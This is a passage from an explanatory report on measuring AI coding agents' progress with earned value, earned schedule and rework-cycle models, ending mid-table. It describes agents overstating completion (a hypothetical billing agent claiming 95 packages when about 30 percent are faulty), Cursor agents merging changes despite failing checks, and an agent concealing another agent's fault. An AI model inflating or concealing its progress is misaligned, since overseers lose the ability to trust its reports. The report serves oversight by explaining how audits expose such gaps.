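Auditing used between 19 and 38 percent of the system's tokens, depending on the benchmark. If everything else on a billing package cost $50, auditing at those rates would add between $12 and $31. It may offset some of this cost by preventing wasted work. The harness used 2.3 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent on work across several interfaces, but 24 percent fewer on command-line tasks.

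The harness's effect on token use also depended on the model. On 17 game-related tasks, it raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's average use from 10.7 million to 34.3 million tokens but lowered Claude Opus 4.7's from 16.5 million to 11.1 million. Both models scored higher with the harness. Ma and colleagues suggest that Opus, the stronger model, needed fewer rounds of repair.

### Auditing 95 packages on day 7

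At the end of day 7, two days after the deadline, the billing agent claims to have finished 95 of the 100 packages, so its claimed earned value is 95 × $50 = $4,750. The company can't reuse the failure rate from its day 3 check, because the errors in an agent's reports can change with the stage of the work.

It therefore draws 20 of the 95 packages at random, without telling the agent which ones. It rebuilds them on a clean machine and compares the invoices they produce with the old program's invoices, using accounts the agent has never seen. Six of the 20 packages fail.

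The estimated failure rate is 6 ÷ 20, or 30 percent, so about 70 percent of the claimed packages should be sound. Verified earned value is

95 × 0.70 × $50 = $3,325,

and the job is about two thirds complete instead of 95 percent. CPI also falls by 30 percent, whatever the company has spent by then. Strictly speaking, only 14 packages have passed the audit, and they are worth $700. The $3,325 is an estimate for all 95, which works because the company chose the sample at random.

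With only 20 packages in the sample, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 54 percent. If it were 12 percent, a sample of 20 would contain six or more failures only about 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were 54 percent, six or fewer would be about equally rare.

| True failure rate | Sound packages among the 95 | Earned value | Share of the job complete |
|---|---|---|---|
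| 0%, as the agent claims | 95 | $4,750 | 95% |
| 12% | 84 | $4,180 | 84% |
| 30% | 66 or 67 | $3,325 | 67% |
| 54% | 44 | $2,185 | 44% |

Even at the favorable end of the range, the agent has overstated its earned value by more than $500. If the company audited 40 packages and 12 failed, the range would narrow to between 17 and 47 percent. These ranges are slightly too wide because the formula doesn't account for the sample being a large share of all the packages.

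The audit can also miss faults. Suppose its tests catch four out of five faulty packages and never reject a sound one. Six failures would then suggest about 7.5 faulty packages in the sample, or 37.5 percent, and earned value would fall to about $2,970. The company could estimate how many faults its tests miss by breaking a few copies of finished modules and counting how many still pass.

On day 3, two of the 12 packages checked had failed, or 17 percent. The agent's work may have got worse since then, but samples this small could easily differ by that much by chance. The causes of the six new failures are more informative. If all six come from one rounding error in the shared currency library, a single repair might restore most of the lost credit, while six unrelated mistakes would take much more work to fix.

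At a failure rate of 30 percent, about 22 of the 75 packages outside the sample are also faulty. If an automatic check costs $2 a package, the company can test all 75 for $150, the budget of three packages.

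## Why reported progress stalls near the end and how to see it earlier

On day 7 the billing agent reported that 95 of its 100 packages were finished, but judging by the audit, about 28 of those were probably faulty. Without the audit, the faults might have turned up a few at a time. The agent would then have repaired old packages about as fast as more faults turned up, and the count could have stayed in the nineties for days. Managers call this pattern the 90 percent syndrome. A project gets to about 90 percent on schedule, stalls, and finishes after about twice the planned time.

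### Two chips that finished late

In their 2003 paper *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome*, Ford and Sterman describe a computer chip project they call Rattlesnake. The 34-week schedule was based on the work passing through each stage once, from product definition to production. At the deadline, the project appeared to be 79 percent complete. At that pace, it would have finished around week 43.

Then the engineers tested the prototype and found major problems, so they revised the design and built another one. The second prototype had further problems and required more changes. The team finished in week 81. The last 21 percent of the work had taken 47 weeks, longer than the first 79 percent.

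A second chip, Python, was 73 percent complete at its deadline in week 39 and was finished in week 69. Progress slowed from 1.8 to 0.9 percent a week. A manager at one company told the researchers that its products took 225 percent of the planned time on average, with a standard deviation of 85 percent, and that its estimates could be off by the length of a whole project.

### Underestimated work and poor visibility

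*Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management* (Abdel-Hamid, 1988) used a simulation to analyze a NASA software project. The syndrome arose because managers had underestimated the job and could not see the work well enough to measure progress precisely. Each problem made the other worse.

Suppose a team lists 100 packages for a job that needs 125. When it has finished 90, it reports 90 percent, but it has done only 72 percent of the job. If nine of the 90 also contain hidden faults, the true figure is about 65 percent. The team may discover both problems at about the same time, when it tries to integrate the packages. *Dynamics Software Life cycle Model* (Neimeier, 1994) cites a book by Abdel-Hamid and Madnick for the similar point that managers generally don't know a software project's real progress until it is about 80 percent complete and the team tests the modules and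 their integration.

Ford and Sterman (1999) object, in an earlier version of *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome*, that projects with a clear and stable scope can also stall. The billing job has a clear and stable scope because the old program fixes it. If such a job gets stuck at 95 percent, hidden faults are a more likely cause than missing packages.

### The rework cycle

*The rework cycle* (Cooper, 1993) explains how hidden faults delay a project. Cooper, a consultant whose firm simulated large development projects, describes a project as work flowing between four pools.

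1. **Work to be done** holds everything at the start. People take pieces from it and complete them.
2. **Work really done** receives the sound pieces, which nobody will have to touch again.
3. **Undiscovered rework** receives the faulty pieces. Nobody has noticed the faults yet, so progress reports count these pieces as done.
4. **Known rework** receives a faulty piece once someone finds the fault. Someone then has to do the piece again, and the new version may be faulty too.

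On the billing job, the late-payment module might pass its tests on Monday but charge the wrong fee to customers who change plans mid-month. On Tuesday the agent might write a module for reminder letters that uses the same wrong fee. The company finds the fault on Wednesday, when it compares complete invoices, and now has two packages to repair. Until then the late-payment module is undiscovered rework, but it still counts as $50 of earned value. Cooper says most rework is discovered in later work or testing, sometimes after months or years, when other work already depends on the error.

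Reported progress is therefore the sum of work really done and undiscovered rework. A fast agent can raise this sum quickly without getting much done. An agent that completes 20 packages a day, half of them correctly, adds 10 a day to the work really done. An agent that completes 15 a day, 80 percent of them correctly, adds 12, but its reported progress rises more slowly at first.

Cooper calls the sound share "quality". If quality is *q*, the first pass leaves a share 1 − *q* of the work to redo, the second leaves (1 − *q*)², and so on. The total amount of work is

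1 + (1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² + … = 1 ÷ *q*.

At a quality of 0.20, a team does the equivalent of the whole job five times.

*The Rework Cycle* (Cooper, 1993), a companion article, gives ranges for dozens of real projects. The last column is calculated from the formula, except for the upper figure for commercial software, which is roughly the highest quality Cooper found.

| Type of project | Full rounds of rework | Quality |
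|---|---|---|
| Commercial software | Very little to 1.5 | About 0.9 to 0.40 |
| Large construction | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.67 to 0.29 |
| Electronic systems | 1 to 9 | 0.50 to 0.10 |
| Military aerospace | 4 or more | 0.20 or lower |

These figures are probably worse than those for projects in general because, as Cooper acknowledges, managers rarely hire consultants for easy projects that are running smoothly. The construction projects were power plants and warships that each cost well over $1 billion. An overseer can use the formula for an agent, but has to measure the agent's quality directly.

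### Estimating quality and discovery time

Cooper estimates quality by counting revisions. Suppose engineers issue 500 first revisions of their drawings and later issue 350 second revisions. Then 70 percent of the first revisions needed more work, and quality in that round was 1 − 350 ÷ 500 = 0.30. Later revisions usually take less effort than earlier ones, so Cooper adjusted his figures for the difference.

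An overseer also needs to know the discovery time, which is how long a fault stays hidden. Cooper suggests plotting separate running totals of first releases, first revisions, second revisions and so on. The horizontal distance between neighboring curves gives the typical delay. In design work, this delay was usually between a quarter and three quarters of the original effort's planned length. For a five-day agent run, the same proportions would mean about one to four days. Faults in the much shorter agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied typically stayed hidden for a similar share of the run.

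Cooper also simulated projects that took different amounts of time to discover faults. Finding faults sooner shortened the schedule most when the quality of work was neither very high nor very low. High-quality work had few faults to find. Teams whose work was very poor found faults quickly but made new ones while repairing them, so Cooper advises improving the quality of work before trying to find faults sooner.

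### When 70 percent means 30

Cooper charts reported progress against real progress to show how much they can differ. For a finished project, he calculates real progress at any date as the hours spent up to that date divided by the total hours the project took. Nobody can do this during the project, because the total isn't known yet.

At a typical quality and discovery time, an honest manager might report 90 percent when the project is really 75 or 80 percent complete. Earlier on, the gap can be much larger. One of Cooper's clients had 1,000 people working on a new system that seemed to be two thirds to three quarters complete. After they worked on it for another year, which the client called the "Lost Year", it seemed to have made no progress or even lost ground.

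By Cooper's account, the project really went from about 30 percent complete to 60 percent that year, while reported progress stayed around 70 percent. The team did a lot of new work, but it also found and corrected faults in work it had already counted.

Cooper's charts come from simulations, and his firm sold this kind of analysis. The charts show convincingly how reported progress can stall while work continues, but they can't show how many projects stall for this reason.

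### A nine-day example

A small model, separate from the billing run, shows how this happens. An agent has 100 packages and can attempt up to 20 a day. On average, 70 percent of its attempts are sound. The rest look finished until a test exposes the fault at the end of the second day after the attempt. The agent can start repairing them the next morning, and its repairs are also sound 70 percent of the time. The fractions in the table are averages over many such runs.

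| Day | Packages attempted | Faults found that evening | Reported as done | Really done | Hidden faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| 3 | 20 | 6 | 54 | 42 | 12 |
| 4 | 20 | 6 | 68 | 56 | 12 |
| 5 | 20 | 6 | 82 | 70 | 12 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 94 | 82.6 | 11.4 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 | 94 | 86.8 | 7.2 |
| 8 | 6 | 5.4 | 94.6 | 91.0 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 98.2 | 94.8 | 3.4 |

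The report rises by 20 packages a day for the first two days, because no fault has had time to appear. From day 3 it rises by 14 a day. On day 7 the agent redoes six packages, and that evening the test exposes six faults from day 5, so the report stays at 94. But 4.2 of the six repairs are sound, so real progress rises from 82.6 to 86.8. Over days 7 and 8 together, the report gains 0.6 packages while real progress gains 8.4.

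The agent also has too little to do. It could attempt 20 packages on day 7, but only six are on its list. Another 11.4 need repair, but nobody knows which ones. More computing power would not help at this point, but finding the faults sooner would.

| When faults come to light | Really done at the end of day 7 | Day real progress passes 95% |
|---|---|---|
| The same evening | 95.2% | 7 |
| The next evening | 91.0% | 8 |
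| Two evenings later | 86.8% | 10 |

The agent needs about 143 attempts in all three cases, because 100 ÷ 0.7 is about 143. In the model, earlier discovery saves time without reducing the work. In a real run it would probably reduce the work too, because the agent would build fewer packages on top of faulty ones, an effect the model leaves out.

It is also a common mistake to estimate quality from all the work so far, including work whose faults are still hidden. In the model, the test has exposed six faults in 60 attempts by the end of day 3, which suggests a quality of 0.90. But all six are in the 20 packages from day 1, and the faults from days 2 and 3 have yet to appear. The day 1 packages alone give the correct figure of 0.70. An overseer should therefore group packages by the day the agent finished them, and judge quality only from groups old enough for most faults to have appeared.

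Earned value specialists have their own correction for rework. Lipke (2020), in *Schedule Performance Impact from Rework*, subtracts the rework that is likely when people do tasks out of order, before they have all the information they need. If *P* is the share of earned value that matches the planned order and *C* is the fraction of the job complete, the expected rework is

*R* = (1 − *C* × *e*^(−0.5 × (1 − *C*))) × (1 − *P*) × EV.

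At the end of day 3, the billing agent had claimed 48 packages, so *C* was 0.48 and earned value was $2,400. If a tenth of that value came from work done out of order, *R* would be $151, or about three packages.

Lipke's rule of thumb is that this correction usually stops mattering once a project has earned half its budget. That may be true for work done out of order, but applying the rule to all rework would be a mistake. The agent in the model could follow its plan perfectly, which would make *R* zero, and still have 12 hidden faults when it reported 82 percent.

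### Telling a stalled report from stalled work

Reported progress sometimes stalls because the work itself has stopped advancing. Lin describes a case at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. In one early setup, many agents worked on the same project with no agent in charge. They avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so the code kept changing for long periods without progress.

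An agent can also undo its own progress by breaking something that used to work, which programmers call a regression. Regressions tend to become more common as a job nears completion, because there is more finished work to break. Suppose that each time the agent completes a package, every finished package has a 1 percent chance of breaking. With 10 packages finished, each new one breaks 0.1 others on average. With 90 finished, it breaks 0.9, so the count of working packages rises by only 0.1 each time, even if the tests catch every break immediately.

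The net number of finished packages looks much the same in all these cases. To tell them apart, the overseer needs separate counts of packages finished and packages reopened, and needs to know when each fault was introduced. The harness can date a fault by restoring the project to the version that was credited as finished and running the current test on it. If that version fails, the fault was already there when the credit was given, and if it passes, a later change caused the fault.

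| | Old faults coming to light | New changes breaking old work | Agent stuck on one problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages finished each day | Several | Several | Few or none |
| Packages reopened each day | About as many | About as many | Few or none |
| Credited version passes today's test | No | Yes | Usually nothing to test |
| Work really done | Rising | Flat | Flat |

Both kinds of fault can occur in the same run, so the overseer should look at the proportion of each. Counting the attempts on each package also helps. If 70 percent of attempts are sound, only about one package in 400 should need a sixth attempt. A package that reaches its sixth is probably harder than the rest, or depends on something broken elsewhere.

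### Late regressions in two agent builds

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini at Anthropic, gives the clearest account of late regressions in agents' work. Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Over two weeks in early 2026, they wrote 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000.

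Near the end, the agents began to break existing features frequently when they added new ones. Carlini responded by adding continuous integration, which automatically tests submitted changes, and stricter rules to stop those changes from breaking existing code. The finished compiler could build Linux for three types of processor and passed 99 percent of the tests in most of its test suites. Carlini tried hard to fix several remaining limitations but did not fully succeed, and new features and repairs still frequently broke working code.

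This matches the regression pattern better than Cooper's. Carlini doesn't report how many changes caused regressions, so readers can't calculate the regression rate or plot the agents' real progress. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which may cause fewer regressions.

Cursor's best-known build, a web browser, shows how faults can pile up when agents keep working despite failed checks. Hundreds of agents worked on it at once for nearly a week. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Michael Truell, as saying that the browser "kind of works". The blogger embedding-shapes (2026) tried about 100 recent versions of the code and found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor had also accepted recent changes while its automatic checks were failing.

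The programmer Simon Willison reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor fixed the worst of this within days by repairing the checks and adding the missing build instructions, after which he built and ran the browser himself. Lin adds in *Towards self-driving codebases* that Cursor had expected imperfections and never meant outsiders to use the browser. He describes the result as "almost entirely runnable".

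A broken build can be easy to repair and still make progress hard to measure. While the program doesn't compile, nobody can run the tests that need a working program, so the faults those tests would catch stay hidden. If the billing software stopped compiling on day 2 and the agent repaired it on day 4, the company would have no invoice comparisons for two days and no reliable way to credit new work packages.

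The browser's structure may also have made regressions more likely. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability and 2.1 for architecture, and found it tightly coupled, meaning its parts depend heavily on one another. A repair to one part of such a program can easily break another. The company sells the software that produced these scores, which measure the code's structure rather than how often changes broke it.

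Another of Cursor's agent projects was much more like the billing job. In Cursor's own product, agents replaced Solid, a framework for building user interfaces, with React, another such framework. The work took more than three weeks, with about 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions. Lin wrote that it was passing the automatic tests and early checks but still needed careful review. A simple progress report might have put it at 100 percent while an unknown amount of rework remained.

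### Running many agents at once

Adding agents when one falls behind schedule can increase rework. Cooper warned that tightly scheduled, parallel tasks multiply later rework because more work is built on each hidden fault. Agents can make this problem extreme. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) reports that Cursor's browser project had about 2,000 agents running at its peak and thousands of changes an hour. Even at 1,000 changes an hour, a fault that took a day to find would have 24,000 later changes on top of it.

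Ford and Sterman studied a similar problem in their simulation of the Python chip project by letting later stages start before earlier ones had finished. With 50 percent more overlap than in the real project, the simulated project finished 22 percent sooner. Another 50 percent cut the time by only 6 percent more, and overlap beyond that saved almost no time. In their earlier version, 25 percent less overlap delayed the project by 34 weeks, but 25 percent more sped it up by only 7 percent.

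The faster simulated project delivered a worse chip. With 50 percent more overlap, the errors left at delivery rose from 5 to 6.7 percent of the work, but the total work fell from 1.55 to 1.27 times the original scope. Later stages did much of their work before anyone could detect earlier errors, and more of those errors reached the customer unrepaired. Someone watching only cost and schedule would have thought the project had improved. Part of the fall in quality comes from the model's assumption, based on the researchers' fieldwork, that people catch fewer errors as overlap increases.

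Ford and Sterman (2003) used the same chip in *The Liar's Club* to study what happens when people hide known faults. The title comes from a defense contractor's weekly meetings, where team leaders concealed their delays and hoped someone else would have to admit to one first. In the simulation, the people working on the stages before final testing hid either none or all of the faults they knew about.

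| Simulated chip, planned for 39 weeks | No faults concealed | All known faults concealed |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | Week 62 | Week 77 |
| Total work compared with original scope | 134% | 200% |
| Errors left at delivery | Under 1% | 6.8% |
| Time saved by 50% more overlap | Almost 30 weeks | 11 weeks |

Concealing faults made progress look faster for most of the original schedule. Then the final tests began to expose the faults, and reported completion fell for about 10 weeks.

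The same can happen with agents, because the simulation treats a concealed fault like one that quality control missed, whatever the motive. If a billing agent notices that another agent's tax module fails on refunds and works around the problem without reporting it, the fault stays hidden. The harness should therefore require every agent to record any fault it encounters, including faults in packages it isn't working on.

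The less the pieces of a job depend on one another, the more of them can be worked on in parallel. Twenty agents could safely write 20 unrelated report templates for the billing company, but they should not start modules that use the shared currency library until the library has passed its tests.

In two projects, the number of agents running was a poor guide to progress. Carlini's agents worked well in parallel while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix. When they moved on to compiling Linux, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Cursor's agents had to reserve tasks in a shared file, and twenty of them slowed to the output of two or three because most were waiting.

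*One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how embedding-shapes directed one agent to build a basic browser with 20,000 lines of code in three days. This is not a fair test of one agent against thousands, because the two browsers had different goals and a person guided the smaller one. But it suggests trying a small team of agents before paying for a large one.

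### What to log during the run

**Reopened packages.** The harness should record every time a package gains or loses credit, and keep the two totals separate. In the nine-day example, the entry for day 7 would be "six finished, six reopened", which is much more informative than "no change". These records also allow a rough estimate of the hidden faults:

hidden faults ≈ packages finished within the last discovery time × (1 − quality).

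On day 5 of the example, the agent had finished 40 packages in the last two days. At a quality of 0.70, about 12 of them should be faulty, so real progress is about 82 − 12 = 70 percent. The estimate relies on quality and discovery time staying the same. An audit of randomly chosen packages provides an independent check.

The **regression rate** is the share of changes that make a previously passing test fail. If 14 of 200 changes break a passing test, the rate is 7 percent. The overseer should also divide the number of packages that break by the number the agent finishes. If this ratio is 0.5, finishing the last 10 packages will take about 20 completions. At 0.9 it will take about 100, and at 1 the agent will make no net progress.

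The harness can log each fault's **age when found**, which is the time between the change that caused it and its discovery. For an old fault, this is usually the time since its package first earned credit. The average age will be misleadingly low early in the run, because a fault found on day 2 can't be three days old. If the average is still rising late in the run, the everyday tests are missing faults that only later work exposes. The overseer can then add a test for that type of fault and run it on all the finished packages.

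**Early integration tests**

One of Cooper's clients used to test the whole prototype only after most of the product was complete, and it kept announcing launch dates and missing them. When it started testing much earlier, it spent more on tests, but total time and cost fell significantly. Managers found the early run of bad news "a bit scary", and an overseer may react the same way when an agent's reported progress drops on day 2.

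The billing company can use a method from Carlini to start integration tests before the agent has translated all the modules. To locate the Linux bugs, he compiled most of the files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new one. If the result failed, the harness could switch some of the selected files back to GCC to narrow down the cause. If the two languages can exchange data, the company could likewise combine the agent's finished modules with the old versions of the rest and produce a few hundred complete invoices every night. If one of 100 new modules is faulty, the company can find it in at most seven runs by switching half of the remaining candidates back to the old versions each time.

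Some faults appear only when two new modules run together. Carlini's agents had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together. With 100 modules there are 4,950 possible pairs, too many to test one by one, so the nightly run should use as many new modules together as possible.

Full tests can be slow, and Carlini found that agents would spend hours running them if left alone. He added a fast option that ran only 1 or 10 percent of the tests. Each agent reran the same sample, so it could recognize a regression, but the samples varied between agents so that together they covered every test. A single billing agent could test a fixed sample of accounts after each change and the full set every night, so the company would find most regressions within a day.

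## Measuring lateness after the deadline has passed

At the end of day 7, the billing agent is two days past its deadline. Its claimed earned value is $4,750 against a planned value of $5,000, which gives an SPI of 0.95 and suggests the job is only slightly late. If the agent finishes nothing on days 8 and 9, SPI will still be 0.95.

### Why SPI always ends at 1

From the deadline onward, the whole plan is due, so PV = BAC. A finished job has earned its whole budget, so EV = BAC, and SPI = BAC ÷ BAC = 1.

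Neither line depends on the date the work ended, so the result is the same for a job that finishes a day late or ten years late. GAO's railway was due in 4 weeks but was on pace to take 12. If the crew keeps laying track at the same slow pace, SPI will rise from 0.33 in week 4 to 1.00 in week 12, even though the railway will be finished 8 weeks late.

*Scheduling's Most Controversial Topics* (Qualls and Hastings, 2024) gives the example of a school relay team that plans to run four legs of 60 seconds each. One runner falls, two handoffs go wrong, and the team takes 4.9 minutes instead of 4. SPI is still 1.0 at the end, because all four runners have finished.

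After the deadline, SPI equals EV ÷ BAC, the share of the job that is complete. An overseer can still use it to track completion, but it no longer measures how late the job is.

### Turning earned value into days

Lipke introduced earned schedule in 2003 to solve this problem. The method calculates when the completed work was due, rather than how much work was due by today. It uses the same planned and earned values as before.

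Let *N* be the last full day by which the plan expected no more than the present earned value. The remaining credit counts as a fraction of the next day:

ES = *N* + (EV − PV at day *N*) ÷ (PV at day *N* + 1 − PV at day *N*)

The billing plan called for $4,000 by the end of day 4 and $5,000 by the end of day 5. With $4,750 earned, ES is 4 + 750 ÷ 1,000, or 4.75 days. Three more figures follow from it:

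- SPI(t) = ES ÷ time elapsed = 4.75 ÷ 7 = 0.68
- Delay = time elapsed − ES = 7 − 4.75 = 2.25 days
- Forecast duration = planned duration ÷ SPI(t) = 5 ÷ 0.68 = 7.4 days

For the relay team, SPI(t) is 4 ÷ 4.9, or 0.82, and it stays there after the race.

At the end of day 3, the billing agent had claimed $2,400, so ES was 2.4 days and SPI(t) was 0.80, the same as SPI. In this job, the two indices agree until the deadline because the plan calls for the same amount of work every day. With an uneven plan, they can differ before the deadline.

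### A finish that stays half a day away

Earned schedule shows that the job is late, but it forecasts poorly once work has stalled. The table assumes that the agent earns nothing more between day 7 and day 9. The verified columns use the audit's estimate that about 70 percent of the claimed packages are sound.

| | Day 7, claimed | Day 9, claimed | Day 7, verified | Day 9, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
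| Earned value | $4,750 | $4,750 | $3,325 | $3,325 |
| SPI | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SPI(t) | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Forecast finish | Day 7.4 | Day 9.5 | Day 10.5 | Day 13.5 |

On day 7, the claimed figures give a forecast of 0.4 days to finish. Two days later, with nothing more done, the forecast is 0.5 days. The formula applies the average pace so far to the remaining work, and 95 packages in nine days is still more than ten a day. At that pace, the last five would take half a day. Each idle day therefore moves the forecast finish back by slightly more than a day.

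Using verified earned value makes the forecast more realistic but doesn't fix the problem. The forecast time remaining still grows, from 3.5 days on day 7 to 4.5 days on day 9.

If a late job is still making progress, its forecast time remaining should shrink. *Show Me The Schedule Metrics* (Cassidy, 2025) tracks a project that was planned to take 13 months and had an SPI(t) of around 0.80. Between months 6 and 10, the forecast finish varied between months 14.8 and 16.5, but the forecast time remaining fell from 9.8 months to 6.3. If the forecast time remaining on an agent run hasn't fallen over several readings, the overseer should stop relying on the forecast date.

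The plan can allow for a slow finish. Suppose the billing company had planned to finish 95 packages by the end of day 4 and kept all of day 5 for the last five. With 95 packages claimed on day 7, ES would be 4 days, SPI(t) would be 0.57, and the forecast finish would be day 8.75. This forecast is more cautious than day 7.4, but it would also keep moving later during a stall.

A better remedy is to use the rate of verified progress over a recent window:

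time remaining = packages not yet verified ÷ packages verified per day in the window

The billing company's checks suggested about 40 sound packages on day 3 and 66.5 on day 7, a gain of 6.6 a day. At that rate, the remaining 33.5 would take about five more days, so the run would finish around day 12. If the verified count is still 66.5 on day 9, the rate for the last two days is zero and the formula gives no finish date, which is correct for a run that has stopped making progress.

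The day 12 forecast is rough because both counts come from small samples. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 12 packages a day.

The length of the window matters too. If packages finish at random times, a count of *n* typically varies by about the square root of *n*. At 6.6 packages a day, a one-day count would vary by about 40 percent and a four-day count by about 20 percent. But a four-day window could take most of four days to show a complete stop, so it makes sense to use both. The count should subtract packages that have lost their credit. While old faults are being found, subtracting these packages can make progress look slower than it is, for the reasons given in the discussion of late stalls.

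Qualls and Hastings also distinguish how fast work is progressing from how late it is. They label one case "fast and late" because it is nine days late with an index of 1.3. An overseer might let such a run continue but worry about one that was equally late and getting slower.

### A test on 64 late contracts

*Earned Schedule 10 Years Later* (Crumrine, Ritschel and White, 2014) compared the two indices using 1,087 readings from 64 completed contracts for US Air Force aircraft and missiles. It treated an index below 0.90 as a sign of trouble. The table shows how many contracts were below that level at each stage.

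| Share of contract complete | SPI(t) below 0.90 | SPI below 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 12 |
| 40% | 17 | 11 |
| 50% | 11 | 4 |
| 60% | 14 | 5 |
| 80% | 15 | 2 |
| 90% | 20 | 1 |

SPI(t) was closer to the final schedule result in 58 percent of the readings and SPI in 37 percent, with the rest tied. Some of this advantage is built in, because SPI(t) equals the planned duration divided by the actual duration at the end of a contract. Its late readings therefore have to approach the final result, while those of SPI have to approach 1. *A Comparison of Earned Value Management and Earned Schedule as Schedule Predictors* (Crumrine, 2013), the thesis behind the article, found little difference in accuracy over the first 40 percent of a contract. The 1,087 readings also came from only 64 contracts, so they aren't all independent.

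The evidence on early warning is mixed. In the thesis, SPI first fell below 0.90 when contracts were 18 percent complete on average, compared with 30 percent for SPI(t). But SPI never fell that low on 30 contracts, and SPI(t) never did on 21. The averages therefore cover different groups of contracts, and the SPI(t) average may be later partly because it includes contracts where SPI(t) fell below 0.90 late and SPI never did.

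Crumrine also noticed that an index could dip below 0.90 early in a contract, sometimes at the first reading, and then quickly recover. Crumrine and colleagues therefore counted a problem as detected only if the index stayed low for several consecutive periods. Early readings fluctuate more because they are based on so little work. In the billing plan, 10 packages are due by halfway through day 1, so an agent that is two behind has an SPI of 0.80. By the end of day 4, 80 packages are due, and being two behind gives an SPI of 0.975.

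All 64 contracts finished after their original dates, so the study can't measure false alarms. An index fixed at 0.50 would have flagged every contract correctly. At the 90 percent point, even SPI(t) was below 0.90 on only 20 of the contracts. Its average was 0.92, which suggests that many of the delays were too small to cross the threshold.

The data came from one Air Force purchasing center and excluded fixed-price contracts, which don't require earned value reports. Crumrine describes a simulation by Vanhoucke and Vandevoorde that covered a wider range of cases. Across many simulated projects, earned schedule predicted durations better on average than two rival methods, whether the projects finished early or late. According to *Refining earned schedule*, such an advantage is unsurprising because the method keeps updating its estimate from project data.

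Crumrine also tested an index that divides the planned time still to be earned by the time left before the deadline. On day 3 of the billing run, the agent had 5 − 2.4 = 2.6 days of planned work left and two days to do it in, so it needed to work at 1.3 times the planned pace. Practitioners regard anything above 1.10 as a sign that a project needs major changes to finish on time. Of the 64 contracts, 61 passed 1.10, but on average not until they were 64 percent complete. The index can't be used after the deadline because there is no time left to divide by.

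### Abba's objection

Earned schedule has not become a standard tool. Of the 17 Air Force program offices that answered Crumrine's questions, six used it, all as a secondary check. Qualls and Hastings report that some schedulers call it a "pseudo-science" and fear that companies will use it to replace earned value. Its defenders reply that calculating it requires earned value data.

Wayne Abba, a senior Pentagon analyst of contract performance until 1999, makes a more specific objection in PM World Journal's *On the Origins and History of Earned Value Management*. He says the supposed flaw in SPI is "not a bug, it's a feature", and that the quality of the warning depends on the dates in the baseline. Managers who want to know about trouble as soon as possible should plan each task for its earliest possible finish, while those who prefer not to report delays can use the latest possible finish.

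Suppose the billing agent has finished 30 packages by the end of day 2. A plan based on early dates might call for 40 by then, which gives an SPI of 0.75. A plan that schedules everything as late as possible might call for 25, which gives 1.20. Earned schedule has the same weakness because its dates come from the same plan.

Abba is right that an overseer should want the warning on day 2, well before SPI starts drifting back toward 1. A drawback of early dates, as Qualls and Hastings point out, is that a job can be late against its baseline and still meet its contractual deadline. The choice of dates doesn't affect the proof at the start of this section, because on day 7 the whole $5,000 is due and SPI is 0.95 under either plan.

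### When the agent does the easy packages first

Earned schedule adds all the packages together, so it can hide a delay on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent work. Suppose several agents share the billing job. Of its 100 packages, 60 form this chain and the other 40 are independent report templates and settings. In the chain, the currency library takes one day, the modules that need it take two, and nightly invoice comparisons and repairs take two more. The plan is to finish 30 packages from the chain and 10 independent ones by the end of day 2.

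The agents do all 40 independent packages first and earn the planned $2,000, so SPI and SPI(t) are both 1.00 and the forecast finish is day 5. But the five-day chain hasn't started, so the job can't finish before day 7.

The order would matter less if one agent did all the work and never had to wait, because forty packages would be finished whichever ones they were. Even then, leaving the hard packages until last would make the forecast too optimistic. If the last five billing packages took half a day each, they would take 2.5 days in total, compared with the 0.4 days forecast on day 7.

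Anbari (2012) notes in *The earned schedule* that projects commonly use earned value for cost and the critical path for the schedule, though the two methods rest on different assumptions. Mosaic Projects' *Earned Schedule* recommends earned schedule as a "sanity check" on the critical path schedule. Crumrine and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but they couldn't test the two methods against each other because the earned value data on the aircraft program they examined went three levels down the work breakdown structure, while the schedule data went seven. An agent's overseer can avoid this mismatch by recording budgets and dependencies for the same work packages.

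The overseer can then calculate earned schedule separately for each path. In the example, the chain has an earned schedule of zero after two days, so it is two days late. The independent packages are ahead of plan, but they had slack, so they could have slipped without delaying the finish. Doing them early does not make the project finish sooner. *Eliminating Sub Optimality in EVM Scheduling* (Capone, 2024) proposes a similar method that measures delay along each path and accounts for slack where necessary. Simulated tests on three scenarios supported the method, with the greatest improvement in complex projects with parallel work.

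Lipke detects out-of-order work with schedule adherence, the *P* in the rework formula given earlier. The overseer takes the packages the plan expected by the earned schedule date, here day 2, and calculates the fraction that are finished. The agents have finished only the 10 independent packages of the 40 expected, so adherence is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. An SPI(t) of 1.00 with an adherence of 0.25 means that the agents are doing the planned amount of work, but mostly on the wrong packages.

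Lipke uses the mismatch to identify unfinished packages that the plan expected by now, which may be held up by an obstacle, and packages finished ahead of their turn, which may need rework later. For these agents, the more useful clue is the missing library. The rework formula would predict about $1,050 of rework, or half of everything earned so far, which is far too much for report templates that don't use the library. The prediction would be more believable if the agents had written tax modules by guessing how the library would round currency.

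Adherence is also less informative near the end, when nearly every package is finished and the score is high regardless of the order in which they were done. On day 7, the overseer would learn more by identifying the last five packages and the other work that depends on them.

### Which clock to use

Contractors usually schedule work in calendar time. An agent run's time can be measured in at least three ways, and the planned duration and the elapsed time must be measured the same way.

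| Clock | What it measures | What it hides |
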